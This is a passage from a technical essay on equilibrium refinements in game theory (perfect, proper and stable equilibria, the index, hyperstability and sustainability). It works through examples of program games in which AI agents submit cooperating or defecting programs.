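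Proper equilibrium has the advantage of not depending on how the game tree is drawn. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table is quasi-perfect in every game tree with that table. The reverse is false, as Miltersen and Sørensen showed with a game called "matching pennies on Christmas day". *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes the game. Player 1 hides a coin as heads or tails, and Player 2 wins $1 from Player 1 for guessing correctly. Player 1 may also give Player 2 an extra $1 before the guess, which is a mistake. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, Player 2 always guesses heads after receiving the gift. Properness rules this out. If Player 2 did this, giving the gift with heads would cost Player 1 $2, and giving it with tails would cost $1. The mistake with heads would therefore have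 to be far rarer, so Player 2 should guess tails. The same reasoning rules out always guessing tails, so Player 2 must guess heads and tails with equal probability after the gift.

### How hard the tests are to run

For two players, a computer can check whether an equilibrium is perfect by testing, for each player's strategy, whether some mixture of that player's other strategies never earns less and sometimes earns more. This test is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently even for large payoff tables.

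With a third player, the same check becomes *NP-hard*, meaning no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Miltersen's proof takes an arbitrary three-player game and gives each player one extra strategy, opting out. If anyone opts out, Player 1 receives a fixed amount *r*; otherwise Player 1 receives the usual payoff. The other two always receive 0. Everyone opting out is then a Nash equilibrium. It is perfect if the other two could hold Player 1 below *r* in the original game, because trembles toward the strategies that do so make opting out Player 1's best choice. It is not perfect if Player 1 can always get more than *r*, because no trembles then make opting out the best choice. Working out how far two players can hold down a third is NP-hard, so checking perfection is too. *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements* (Hansen,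 Miltersen and Sørensen, 2010) extended the result to proper, sequential and quasi-perfect equilibrium.

Properness is hard to check even with two players. *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* (Hansen and Lund, 2018) proves that verifying it for a given pure-strategy equilibrium is NP-complete. Finding a proper equilibrium can be easier than checking one that someone else proposes. Sørensen's publication list, *Papers by topic, in reverse chronological order*, describes an algorithm for two-player games that outputs a proper equilibrium and a formula for the trembles that support it, which anyone can use to verify the result quickly. A developer who claims that an arrangement is proper should therefore publish the trembles as well as the strategies. Engineers could then also judge whether those mistakes are realistic.

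In games with many steps, the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a proper equilibrium and finding a Nash equilibrium in such games are equally hard, which settled a question open since 2008. Their method ranks much shorter pieces of the plans by payoff, instead of ranking all the complete plans. For a broader class of compactly described games, called polytope games, they showed that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

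These are worst-case results, and a game with a small library of programs, like the three-program game, is easy to check. The results matter more for a proposal involving a dozen different agents, where even someone with a correct list of everyone's strategies may be unable to check that the arrangement is a perfect equilibrium.

### A machine against a fallible opponent

In the refinements so far, every player can make mistakes. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, study two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, between a machine that never makes mistakes and an opponent that does. In their *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium*, only the fallible player trembles. That player takes each sequence of *k* actions with probability at least ε to the power *k*, and the machine plays a best reply. The equilibrium is the limit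 as ε shrinks to zero.

The main benefit is faster and more reliable computation. In the linear program for the machine's strategy, ε affects only the quantity to maximize and not the constraints, which makes the calculation more stable when ε is tiny. Farina and Sandholm timed the calculation on standard test games and on an endgame from the match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. These are their times for Player 1's strategy:

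| Game | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 8 seconds | 43 seconds | 1 min 36 s |
| Liar's dice | 27 seconds | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Libratus endgame | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

Farina and Sandholm then matched the refined strategies against imperfect opponents, taken from successive stages of a program learning by self-play. The refined strategies usually earned more than ordinary Nash equilibrium strategies. There were exceptions, notably in Liar's dice, where the ordinary solver sometimes happened to find a strategy that exploited the opponent better. They didn't test people, and they caution against treating the results as proof of an advantage over human players. Computing the refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long as computing unrefined ones.

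*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Strong poker programs work out a rough plan for the whole game in advance, then recalculate the part they have reached during play. To keep the new plan safe, they solve an artificial game in which the opponent can choose how to enter that part or decline to enter it. This artificial game usually has infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good within it but differ greatly in how well they perform in the full game. In one small example, the rough plan is to forfeit half the time. This is always a mistake, but the plan still counts as an equilibrium of the artificial game because the opponent declines to enter. Kubíček and colleagues required the opponent to take each of the added options with a small positive probability. In standard test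 games, this reduced how much a perfect opponent could win from the program, sometimes by more than half.

But refinements don't always narrow down the set of equilibria. Ganzfried studies a tiny poker game in which the first player holds a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and can check, bet 1 or bet 2. In equilibrium this player never bets 1, and the second player may plan to call such a bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3. All of these plans are extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect and one-sided quasi-perfect. They also satisfy a version of properness that compares mistakes separately at each decision. To show this for the first two tests, Ganzfried assumes the mistaken bet of 1 is twice as common with a winning hand as with a losing one, which leaves the second player indifferent between calling and folding. Ganzfried's own refinement assumes only the mistake that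 the second player has seen, and selects a calling probability of 5/9. At that value, betting 1 lowers the first player's expected payoff by 1/9 with either hand. Myerson's original definition of properness, which compares mistakes across the two hands, also leads to 5/9.

All these gains come from zero-sum games, where there is nothing to cooperate about. Farina and Sandholm warn against using the one-sided concept elsewhere because it can allow empty threats, such as a market owner's plan to fight any firm that enters. If the other firm is a machine that never enters by mistake, the owner never has to carry out the threat. In the three-program game, the one-sided concept would allow the fallible player to submit CooperateBot with probability up to 2/3, since submitting it does no harm when the partner never submits DefectBot by accident. Ordinary perfection allows only one cooperative equilibrium,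 in which both players always submit DupocBot.

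## Testing against every small mistake: strategically stable sets

An equilibrium passes Selten's test if it survives one suitable pattern of rare mistakes. That is a weak guarantee for two AI systems with unpredictable faults, and a developer would rather know that cooperation survives every such pattern. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) traces the work of Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens to this stronger requirement. In some games no single equilibrium meets it, so *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) applies this stronger test to sets of equilibria.

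A *stable set* is a closed set of Nash equilibria that passes a test against every pattern of small mistakes and contains no smaller closed set that passes. In the test, every strategy of every player has some small positive probability of being played by mistake. Whatever these probabilities are, the game with those mistakes must have an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and the rarer the mistakes, the closer it must be. That member can differ from one pattern of mistakes to another.

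Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every game has at least one stable set. They considered the move from points to sets a minor change, because stable sets are single points in all *generic* games, those whose payoffs contain no coincidental ties. But program games are full of ties, because many different pairs of programs take the same two actions.

### Why the solution has to be a set

Kohlberg and Mertens began with a list of conditions that any good solution should satisfy. De Stefano Grigis (2015), in *Essays on Nash Equilibrium Refinements*, a thesis begun under Mertens, sets out the list, which includes these four:

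- Backward induction: the solution contains an equilibrium in which every player would choose sensibly at every decision, even at decisions the players never reach.
- Invariance: the solution stays the same if someone writes the game down differently, for example by listing a mixture of existing strategies as a separate strategy.
- Admissibility: no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- Iterated dominance: the solution contains a solution of the smaller game that remains after deleting a dominated strategy.

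No single equilibrium can satisfy all of these in every game. Admissibility conflicts with iterated dominance in the game from Kohlberg and Mertens's paper with rows Up, Middle and Down. Up is always best for the row player. If we delete Down, Left weakly dominates Right for the column player. If we delete Middle instead, Right weakly dominates Left. A solution that respects both deletions has to include both Up with Left and Up with Right.

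Backward induction conflicts with invariance in another of their games, which Hillas and Kohlberg discuss. Player 1 can either take 1 from Player 2 and end the game, or enter a guessing game in which the winner takes 2 from the loser. Player 1 then chooses Middle or Bottom while Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and Player 1 wins with Middle against Left or Bottom against Right. Backward induction implies that Player 2 should plan to choose Left with probability 1/2.

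Now suppose that after entering, Player 1 can also toss a fair coin, taking the safe 1 on heads and playing Middle on tails. This adds nothing new, since Player 1 could have randomized between the safe 1 and Middle from the start. But under backward induction, Player 2 now chooses Left with probability 5/12, and a biased coin would give a different probability. Invariance requires the same solution for all these versions of the game, so the solution must contain all of these equilibria. Player 1 takes the safe 1 in all of them, and they differ only in a plan that Player 2 never carries out.

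### Stable sets in the three-program game

Mutual DupocBot is a stable set with one member, because submitting DupocBot remains the best reply under every small tremble.

Mutual defection fails the test, because DefectBot remains a best reply only if mistaken CooperateBots are at least twice as common as mistaken DupocBots. If the two mistakes are equally common, both players switch to DupocBot, so the game with those mistakes has no equilibrium near mutual defection. One such pattern of mistakes is enough to fail the test.

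Properness also ruled out mutual defection, but it did so by assuming that mistakes are rarer when they lower a player's own payoff more. Stability doesn't need that assumption, but failing the test is weaker evidence about what will happen. It means only that some pattern of faults would end mutual defection, and the developers' actual faults may follow a different pattern.

Adding the CooperateBot with the 0.1 fee to a library of only DefectBot and DupocBot made mutual defection perfect. But mutual defection is unstable with or without CooperateBot, because some trembles make CooperateBot rare.

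### Forward induction

When another player makes an unexpected move, a player can treat it as a mistake or ask what the other hoped to gain by it. Game theorists call the second approach *forward induction*. Govindan and Wilson (2025) illustrate it with a small game in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*. Player 1 can stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter and choose Top or Bottom. If Player 1 enters, Player 2 chooses Left or Right without knowing whether Player 1 chose Top or Bottom.

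| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Player 2 plans to choose Right, Player 1 does best to stay out. But Player 1 gives up a certain payoff of 2 by entering, and only Top can give more than that. Player 2 should therefore expect Top after entry and choose Left, so Player 1 should enter and get 3.

Staying out is nevertheless part of a proper equilibrium. If Player 2 plans to choose Right, Top earns 0 and Bottom earns 1, so Myerson's rule makes Bottom a much more likely mistake than Top, and Right is the best response to Bottom. De Stefano Grigis uses a similar game to show that proper equilibria can violate forward induction. Stability rules out this equilibrium because Player 2 does better with Left if mistakes to Top are more than three times as common as mistakes to Bottom.

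Kohlberg and Mertens proved more generally that if we delete any strategy that is an inferior reply at every equilibrium in a stable set, the set still contains a stable set of the smaller game. This gives a second argument against mutual defection. CooperateBot earns −1 against DefectBot while the other two programs earn 0, so we can delete CooperateBot. DupocBot then weakly dominates DefectBot. Intuitively, a player who expected DefectBot but submitted something else would sooner have picked DupocBot than CooperateBot.

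Forward induction can mislead a player whose opponent is faulty software. If a bug made Player 1 enter, Top may be no more likely than Bottom, and Player 2 would be wrong to infer a purpose from the move. Stability leads to the same conclusion as forward induction without assuming that moves have a purpose, because an equilibrium has to survive both the trembles in which Top is the more common mistake and those in which Bottom is.

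Newer refinements don't always preserve this property. Francesc Dilmé's *sequentially stable outcomes*, which Govindan and Wilson discuss, must survive small trembles and small payoff changes together. Staying out passes this test if Player 1 first decides whether to enter and then chooses between Top and Bottom, but fails if Player 1 chooses among all three options at once, even though the payoff table is the same.

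### What one more program changes

Duclaux and colleagues define a program called DupocTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent is DupocBot and otherwise cooperates. It is in effect a CooperateBot with one name on a blacklist. DupocBot cannot prove that DupocTrollBot will cooperate with it, since that is false, so the two defect against each other. The row player's payoffs are now:

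| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against DupocTrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DupocTrollBot** | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

CooperateBot weakly dominates DupocTrollBot, and no player uses DupocTrollBot in any equilibrium. The Nash equilibria are still mutual defection and the square in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability at most 2/3 and DupocBot otherwise.

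But the new program changes which mistakes are possible. Let *c*, *d* and *p* again be the probabilities with which the opponent submits CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, and let *t* be the probability of DupocTrollBot. The expected payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2*c* − *d* + 2*p* + 2*t*
- DefectBot: 3*c* + 3*t*
- DupocBot: 2*c* + 2*p*
- DupocTrollBot: 2*c* − *d* + 2*t*

CooperateBot earns 2*t* − *d* more than DupocBot, so it is the better choice whenever *t* is more than half of *d*. Suppose both players intend to submit DupocBot, but each mistakenly submits DefectBot 1% of the time and DupocTrollBot 1% of the time. DupocBot then earns 1.96 and CooperateBot earns 1.97, so both players have a reason to switch.

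As they switch, DefectBot becomes more attractive. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, it earns 1 − 3*p* more than CooperateBot, so the two do equally well when *p* has fallen to 1/3. In the new equilibrium, players also submit DefectBot deliberately, just often enough to raise *d* to 2*t*, which makes CooperateBot and DupocBot equally good. With the 1% mistakes above, each player submits CooperateBot about 63.7% of the time, DupocBot 33.3%, DefectBot 2% and DupocTrollBot 1%. The first three programs all earn 1.94.

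As the mistakes become rarer, this equilibrium approaches the mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot. If mistaken DupocBots are common enough to rule out mutual defection, the game with these mistakes has no other equilibrium, so a stable set must contain the mixture. It must also contain mutual DupocBot, to cover the cases where DupocTrollBot is a rarer mistake.

Mutual DupocBot remains a proper equilibrium. DefectBot earns more than DupocTrollBot unless the opponent is certain to submit DupocBot, so Myerson's rule makes mistaken DupocTrollBots far rarer than mistaken DefectBots, and *t* never reaches half of *d*. Whether a developer can rely on this depends on what causes the mistakes. A cooperative program with a compatibility bug that affects one particular partner behaves like DupocTrollBot, and such a bug could easily be more common than one that makes a program defect against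 everyone.

The guarantee for mutual DupocBot is therefore much weaker with four programs than with three. With three, it was ε-robust with ε = 2/3, so it withstood any mistakes that happened less than two-thirds of the time. With four, it isn't ε-robust for any error rate, because CooperateBot is the better reply if all the mistakes are DupocTrollBots. The cooperative outcome still survives, since both players cooperate with certainty everywhere in the square, but the set now includes equilibria in which a player loses nothing by switching to DefectBot. Anyone who certifies an arrangement as stable has to list the programs that could be submitted by accident, including those nobody would choose.

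### Faults in the first definition and Mertens's repair

The stable set with four programs contains only four strategy pairs, in which each player either submits DupocBot for certain or uses the 2/3 mixture. It must include the two pairs where the players differ because their mistakes can differ. If Alice's mistakes include many DupocTrollBots and Bob's include few, only Bob has a reason to move to the mixture, while Alice goes on submitting DupocBot almost all the time. The reverse holds if Bob's mistakes include many and Alice's include few.

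Gaps like this are a known fault of the 1986 definition. If a solution is supposed to describe one pattern of behavior with some details left open, its members should be connected. A more serious fault is that a stable set can lead to a different outcome from the only equilibrium that satisfies backward induction, as in an example by Faruk Gul that Hillas and Kohlberg report. Kohlberg and Mertens knew about these problems and regarded their definition as a first attempt.

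They had also tried larger classes of disturbance. A *fully stable* set survives a broader class of restrictions on the players' strategies and always contains a proper equilibrium, so it satisfies backward induction. A *hyperstable* set survives every small change in payoffs. But both kinds can include weakly dominated strategies. None of the three definitions guarantees both admissibility and backward induction.

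Mertens solved the problem in a series of papers from 1987 onward. He kept the original trembles but required more of a stable set. If the small trembles are pictured as points on a floor, the equilibria of the game with each tremble can be marked above its point, and the marks form a kind of sheet. Under the 1986 definition, the part of the sheet near the stable set only has to cover every point of the floor. Mertens also requires that this part be connected and that its coverage be impossible to undo. In the simplest version of his condition, shifting the sheet continuously while its edges stay in place can never expose a point of the floor. His final version uses algebraic topology. It implies that if some nearby equilibria are counted as +1 and others as −1, the total is the same nonzero number for almost every small tremble.

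This stronger kind of coverage guarantees that the set contains a solution to certain equations, including those that define proper equilibrium. Every stable set in Mertens's sense therefore contains a proper equilibrium, so it satisfies backward induction in every game tree with the same payoff table.

Govindan and Wilson note that in two-player games, Mertens's stable sets are connected components of the set of perfect equilibria. With three programs, the component is still just mutual DupocBot. With four, CooperateBot is no longer weakly dominated, because it does better than DupocBot against DupocTrollBot. Every equilibrium in the square is now perfect, so the stable set grows from one point to the whole square.

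Other researchers changed the perturbations instead. In *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1990), Hillas perturbed the players' best replies directly, aiming to meet every requirement on the original list. Hillas and Kohlberg later acknowledged a problem with invariance and an error in one proof. De Stefano Grigis kept the 1986 approach but added another family of perturbations, avoiding Mertens's topology.

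### From a list of requirements to axioms

Mertens showed that a solution with all the desired properties exists, but other solutions might have had them too. A full justification of stability would have to show that it is the only solution that meets reasonable requirements. Kohlberg and Mertens had written that they did not feel ready for such an approach.

Govindan and Wilson proved in 2006 that two conditions, invariance and a strong form of backward induction, are enough to make every selected set stable in the 1986 sense, apart from minimality. The second condition requires that every small tremble pick out a quasi-perfect equilibrium in the set. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it already refers to every tremble.

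Their 2025 paper removes that weakness. It has three axioms, none of which mentions surviving every tremble:

- Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Adding strategically irrelevant dominated strategies leaves the solutions unchanged.
- Adding strategically irrelevant players leaves them unchanged too.

Govindan and Wilson prove that Mertens's stability satisfies these axioms. If another theory also satisfies them, each of its solutions in a generic game tree with finitely many players must contain a stable set. Each of these solutions leads to a single outcome, so the axioms allow only stable outcomes.

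The program game shows why the word "irrelevant" matters. Kohlberg and Mertens considered requiring that adding any dominated strategy leave the solution unchanged, but dropped the idea because it conflicts with admissibility. Govindan and Wilson's narrower axiom applies only when the new strategy gives the other players nothing new to consider. If CooperateBot is already in the library, a version that lowers its owner's payoff by 0.1 is irrelevant in this sense, since opponents can treat the two as the same program. DupocTrollBot is relevant because it is the only program against which CooperateBot earns more than DupocBot does, so no mixture of the existing programs can substitute for it. The axioms therefore allow the solution to change when DupocTrollBot joins the library.

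The theorem doesn't cover program games, because their payoffs are not generic. Govindan and Wilson leave the nongeneric case open and suggest that the right concept there might be somewhat weaker than stability. Their result for more than two players is weaker than their earlier two-player result, in which solutions must be stable sets, not just contain them.

They also call checking for stability in applications "a forbidding task". They recommend first eliminating dominated strategies and applying forward induction, then testing what remains against trembles that suit the context. For AI agents, those could be faults that engineers have seen. One pattern of faults with no nearby equilibrium is enough to reject an arrangement, just as equally common mistakes were enough to reject mutual defection, but accepting an arrangement requires an argument that covers every pattern.

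### Surviving is not the same as being selected

Every strict equilibrium is a stable set with one member. A player who is the only one to deviate from a strict equilibrium loses some definite amount, and if mistakes are rare enough, they change expected payoffs by less than that amount. The argument applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones.

The Stag Hunt has both kinds. Hillas and Kohlberg give a version in which two players each choose a joint venture or a safe option:

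| | Joint venture | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint venture** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Safe option** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

If both players choose the joint venture, either one would drop from 9 to 7 by switching alone to the safe option. If both play safe, either one would drop from 8 to 0 by switching alone to the joint venture. Both equilibria are strict, so both are stable. Mutual safety would still be stable if it gave each player only 0.01 instead of 8, because a player who switched alone would still get 0.

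Stability also doesn't measure how many errors each equilibrium can withstand. If the other player chooses the joint venture with probability *q*, joining earns 9*q* and playing safe earns 8 − *q*, so joining is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 0.8. The joint venture therefore breaks down once partners fail to join more than 20% of the time, whereas playing safe remains best until partners join by mistake more than 80% of the time. Two AI systems that fail to carry out their part in a quarter of their interactions could not sustain the better equilibrium, even though both equilibria pass the test.

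Kohlberg and Mertens ask only which equilibria are self-enforcing and decline to rank them. A proof that cooperation is stable therefore gives no reason to expect that agents will start cooperating, or resume cooperating after a shock large enough to push them into the other equilibrium.

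## Testing against changed payoffs: the index of an equilibrium

Retraining can change an AI system's goals, and a new pricing plan can change what it costs to run. In a game, either event changes the payoffs. A strict equilibrium survives any small enough change, because a player who deviates alone still loses something. But the three-program game has no strict equilibrium, and even a tiny change can break its ties in either direction. We can use the *index*, a whole number attached to each component of equilibria, to find out which of its equilibria survive. If the index isn't zero, every small enough change in payoffs leaves an equilibrium near the component.

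### Equilibria as fixed points

In 1951, Nash described a rule for adjusting any strategy profile. The rule raises the probability of each strategy that would earn more than the player's current mixture, then rescales each player's probabilities so they add up to 1. The profiles it leaves unchanged, called its *fixed points*, are exactly those in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. These are the Nash equilibria.

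In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, joining earns 9 if the other player joins and 0 otherwise, while playing safe earns 7 or 8. Joining earns more when the other player joins with probability above 0.8. So if both players join with the same probability *q*, the rule raises *q* when *q* is above 0.8 and lowers it when *q* is below 0.8. The rule's fixed points are 0, 0.8 and 1.

Suppose we plot the adjusted probability against *q* and draw the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve crosses this line upward at 0.8. Each upward crossing counts as −1 and each downward crossing as +1. The rule never produces a probability below 0 or above 1, so the curve comes in from above the diagonal and leaves below it. Downward crossings therefore outnumber upward ones by exactly one. Here the fixed points at 0 and 1 count as +1 each and the one at 0.8 counts as −1, for a total of +1.

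With more strategies there is no single curve to follow, so we use the displacement, which is the original profile minus the adjusted one. Its Jacobian matrix lists how the displacement responds to a slight change in each probability, and the index is the sign of that matrix's determinant. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, call an equilibrium *regular* if it moves smoothly when the payoffs change slightly. Every regular equilibrium has index +1 or −1, and every strict equilibrium is regular with index +1. The indices of all the equilibria in a game add up to +1, so a game with three strict equilibria must have others whose indices add up to −2.

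Lloyd Shapley found a simpler formula for two-player games in 1974. At a regular equilibrium, both players use the same number of strategies, *n*. Keep only those strategies in the payoff tables, and add a constant to every payoff if necessary so that all of them are positive, which doesn't affect anyone's best replies. If *A* and *B* are the two players' tables, then:

index = (−1)ⁿ⁺¹ × the sign of (det *A* × det *B*)

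For the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, adding 1 to every payoff gives the row player a table with rows (10, 1) and (8, 9). Its determinant is 10 × 9 − 1 × 8 = 82. The column player's table has the same determinant, so the product of the two determinants is positive. Since *n* is 2, the index is −1. At each strict equilibrium, *n* is 1 and each table is a single positive number, so the index is +1.

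The formula is even simpler when the game is symmetric and both players use the same mixture. The two determinants are then equal, so their product is positive, and the index is +1 if the number of strategies in the mixture is odd and −1 if it is even.

### How equilibria appear and disappear

The index also describes what happens when payoffs change. Picture a floor where each point is a game with particular payoffs, and mark each game's equilibria above its point. The marks form a surface that may fold over itself, so some games have one equilibrium above them and others have three. A regular equilibrium has *degree* +1 if the surface faces up there and −1 if a fold has turned it over. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that the whole surface is a continuously deformed copy of the floor, which implies that the degrees above any regular game add up to +1. Govindan and colleagues explain that an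 equilibrium's degree always equals its index.

At a fold, a layer that faces up meets one that faces down. When the payoffs reach the fold, the equilibria on the two layers merge, and past it both are gone. A regular equilibrium can't vanish alone, because the indices of all the equilibria must always add up to the same total.

This also defines the index of a whole component, where the determinant may be zero. We make a small generic change to the payoffs, meaning one that leaves only regular equilibria, and add up the indices of the equilibria that appear near the component. Govindan and Wilson note in *Characterization of Hyperstability* that every sufficiently small change of this kind gives the same sum. If the sum isn't zero, at least one equilibrium must remain near the component after any such change.

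### The index in the three-program game

DupocBot has to search for a proof before it acts, so running it may cost more than running the other two programs. Suppose the extra cost is a small amount *k*. With *c*, *d* and *p* again standing for the probabilities that the opponent submits CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, the expected payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2*c* − *d* + 2*p*
- DefectBot: 3*c*
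- DupocBot: 2*c* + 2*p* − *k*

Against DefectBot, DefectBot now earns 0, DupocBot earns −*k* and CooperateBot earns −1. This makes mutual defection a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. A second equilibrium appears close to it, in which each player submits DupocBot with probability *k*/2 and DefectBot otherwise. DupocBot and DefectBot each earn 0 against that mixture, and CooperateBot earns less. The mixture uses two programs, so its index is −1.

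Only one equilibrium appears near the square of cooperative equilibria. CooperateBot and DupocBot earn the same when *d* = *k*. CooperateBot and DefectBot earn the same when 2*p* − *d* = *c*, which gives *p* = 1/3 because the three probabilities add up to 1. Each player therefore submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 − *k*, DefectBot with probability *k* and DupocBot with probability 1/3. The mixture uses three programs, so its index is +1. The game has no other equilibria when *k* is small, and the three indices add up to +1 as they should.

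Now suppose DupocBot's owner receives a small bonus instead. DupocBot then earns more than CooperateBot against every program, so nobody submits CooperateBot. Without CooperateBots to exploit, DefectBot earns 0, while DupocBot earns at least the bonus. The only equilibrium is mutual DupocBot, which is now strict.

| Change to DupocBot's payoff | Equilibria near mutual defection | Equilibria near the cooperative square |
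|---|---|---|
| Small cost | Two, with indices +1 and −1 | One, with index +1 |
| Small bonus | None | One, with index +1 |
| **Index of the component** | **0** | **+1** |

Cooperation therefore survives every sufficiently small change in payoffs, but mutual defection, which has index 0, survives only some. Among generic changes, it survives if both players end up slightly better off with DefectBot than with DupocBot against a DefectBot, and disappears if either ends up worse off. If each player's tie breaks at random and independently, mutual defection survives one time in four. If developers know that DupocBot costs more to run, they should include that cost in the game from the start, which gives mutual defection an index of +1. Mutual defection would still be easy to dislodge. With a cost of 0.01, a player does better by switching to DupocBot once the other player submits it more than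 0.5% of the time.

The index is more useful than perfect equilibrium when nobody is sure which programs belong in the library. Adding or deleting a strategy doesn't change a component's index if the strategy is an inferior reply at every equilibrium in the component. CooperateBot is an inferior reply to DefectBot, so mutual defection has index 0 with or without it, whereas under Selten's test mutual defection's result depended on whether CooperateBot was in the library. DupocTrollBot, the program that defects only against DupocBot, earns at most 4/3 against any mixture in the cooperative square, where the other players earn 2. Adding it therefore leaves the square's index at +1, even though it removed mutual DupocBot's protection against an arbitrary 1% of mistakes.

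### Nonzero index and hyperstability

In fixed-point theory, a component is *essential* if every small change to the rule leaves a fixed point nearby. Barrett O'Neill proved in 1953 that a component is essential exactly when its index isn't zero. In games, a nonzero index still guarantees that a component survives small payoff changes. But Pahl (2026) notes in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, citing a 2002 paper by Esther Hauk and Sjaak Hurkens, that a component with index 0 may survive them too. This is because changing payoffs can alter the rule only in certain ways, and these may not include any that would remove the fixed points.

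Govindan and Wilson closed the gap by allowing duplicate strategies. A duplicate gives every player the same payoffs as a strategy, or mixture of strategies, already in the game. Software has many duplicates, such as two builds of a program that differ only in their comments. Kohlberg and Mertens call a set of equilibria *hyperstable* if it survives small payoff changes in every game that results from adding or removing duplicates. These payoff changes may differ between duplicates, for instance because one build runs slightly slower.

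How small the payoff changes must be can depend on which duplicates are present. *Uniform hyperstability* is stricter because it requires a single limit on their size that works whatever duplicates are added. In *Essential Equilibria* (2005), Govindan and Wilson proved that a component is uniformly hyperstable exactly when its index isn't zero. So if a component has index 0, then for any limit, however small, there are duplicates that can be added and a payoff change within the limit that together leave no equilibrium near the component.

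The proof shows that if the index is 0, tiny bonuses that depend on the players' mixtures can be chosen so that no profile near the component is an equilibrium. An ordinary payoff table can't include these bonuses, because its entries depend on the strategies the players end up choosing, not on the probabilities behind them. Adding many closely spaced mixtures as duplicate strategies gives each mixture its own entries, so the table can approximate the bonuses.

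A bonus for DupocBot removes mutual defection in the three-program game without any duplicates, so this construction isn't needed there. For the cooperative square, the theorem guarantees that a single limit on the size of payoff changes protects it, however many equivalent builds the developers release.

In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2024) proved that a nonzero index also characterizes ordinary hyperstability for two-player game trees with generic payoffs. They later extended the result to any number of players. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that this characterization fails for some finite games. The generic result doesn't cover program games, so the result for uniform hyperstability is safer to cite.

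### Cooperation that depends on a later punishment

Pahl and Pimienta also calculated the hyperstable equilibria of several economic examples and compared them with the predictions of other refinements. Small payoff changes can be especially dangerous in a repeated game, where cooperation often depends on a threat that the players never carry out.

A two-period game shows how a small change can undo such cooperation. Alice and Bob first play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then play a coordination game in which each earns 10 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they fail to match. They plan to cooperate and then both choose the first action, for a total of 12 each. If one defects, both will switch to the second action, and the defector will get only 3 + 1 = 4. Neither gains by deviating, and the punishment is itself an equilibrium of the second game.

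Now suppose Bob must pay a tiny amount for any plan that includes punishing Alice, even if he never punishes her. A developer might face such a cost for maintaining a punishment routine. If Alice never defects, Bob saves money by dropping the routine, and Alice can then defect and earn 3 + 10 = 13.

An equilibrium could survive near the original plan only if Alice defected just often enough to offset the routine's payoff penalty. But switching to the second action helps Bob only if Alice switches too, and defecting and then taking the second action earns her at most 4. If she defects at all, she will follow with the first action, and Bob does better by matching her. No equilibrium remains near the plan, so its component has index 0. Changing a payoff has led to the same forward induction argument as before.

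In the three-program game, cooperation survives the payoff deduction for DupocBot because the players submit DefectBot with probability *k*, just often enough to make the proof search worthwhile. Whether a similar adjustment is possible in a repeated game depends on its payoffs. If choosing the second action against the first gave a payoff of 9.95 instead of 0, Alice could occasionally defect and then switch, and an equilibrium close to the original plan would survive the deduction.

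### Sustainable equilibria

In 1996, Roger Myerson proposed judging an equilibrium by whether it could become an established norm. When two people play a familiar game, they know what to expect from how others in their society have played it. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. A society could settle on either outcome, but Myerson argued that the mixed equilibrium, in which the players often fail to coordinate, would not become a norm. He suspected that the index explained the difference.

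Josef Hofbauer turned the idea into a definition. An equilibrium is *sustainable* if someone can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it. The joint venture in the Stag Hunt is sustainable, for example. Suppose each player can also choose a trial run, with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Joint venture | Safe option | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
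| **Joint venture** | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **Safe option** | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Trial run** | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The trial run strictly dominates the safe option, so neither player uses the safe option in equilibrium. With the safe option removed, the joint venture strictly dominates the trial run. Both players choosing the joint venture is now the only equilibrium, although the trial run earns just 8 against the joint venture.

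Govindan and colleagues proved that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1. Arne von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel had already shown this for two-player games. The proof that a sustainable equilibrium has index +1 is short. If an equilibrium is the only one in a game, its index is +1 by the sum rule. Adding or deleting inferior replies doesn't change the index, so it was also +1 in the original game. The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt has index −1, so adding strategies cannot make it the only equilibrium. The converse is much harder to prove because it requires constructing the extra strategies for every game.

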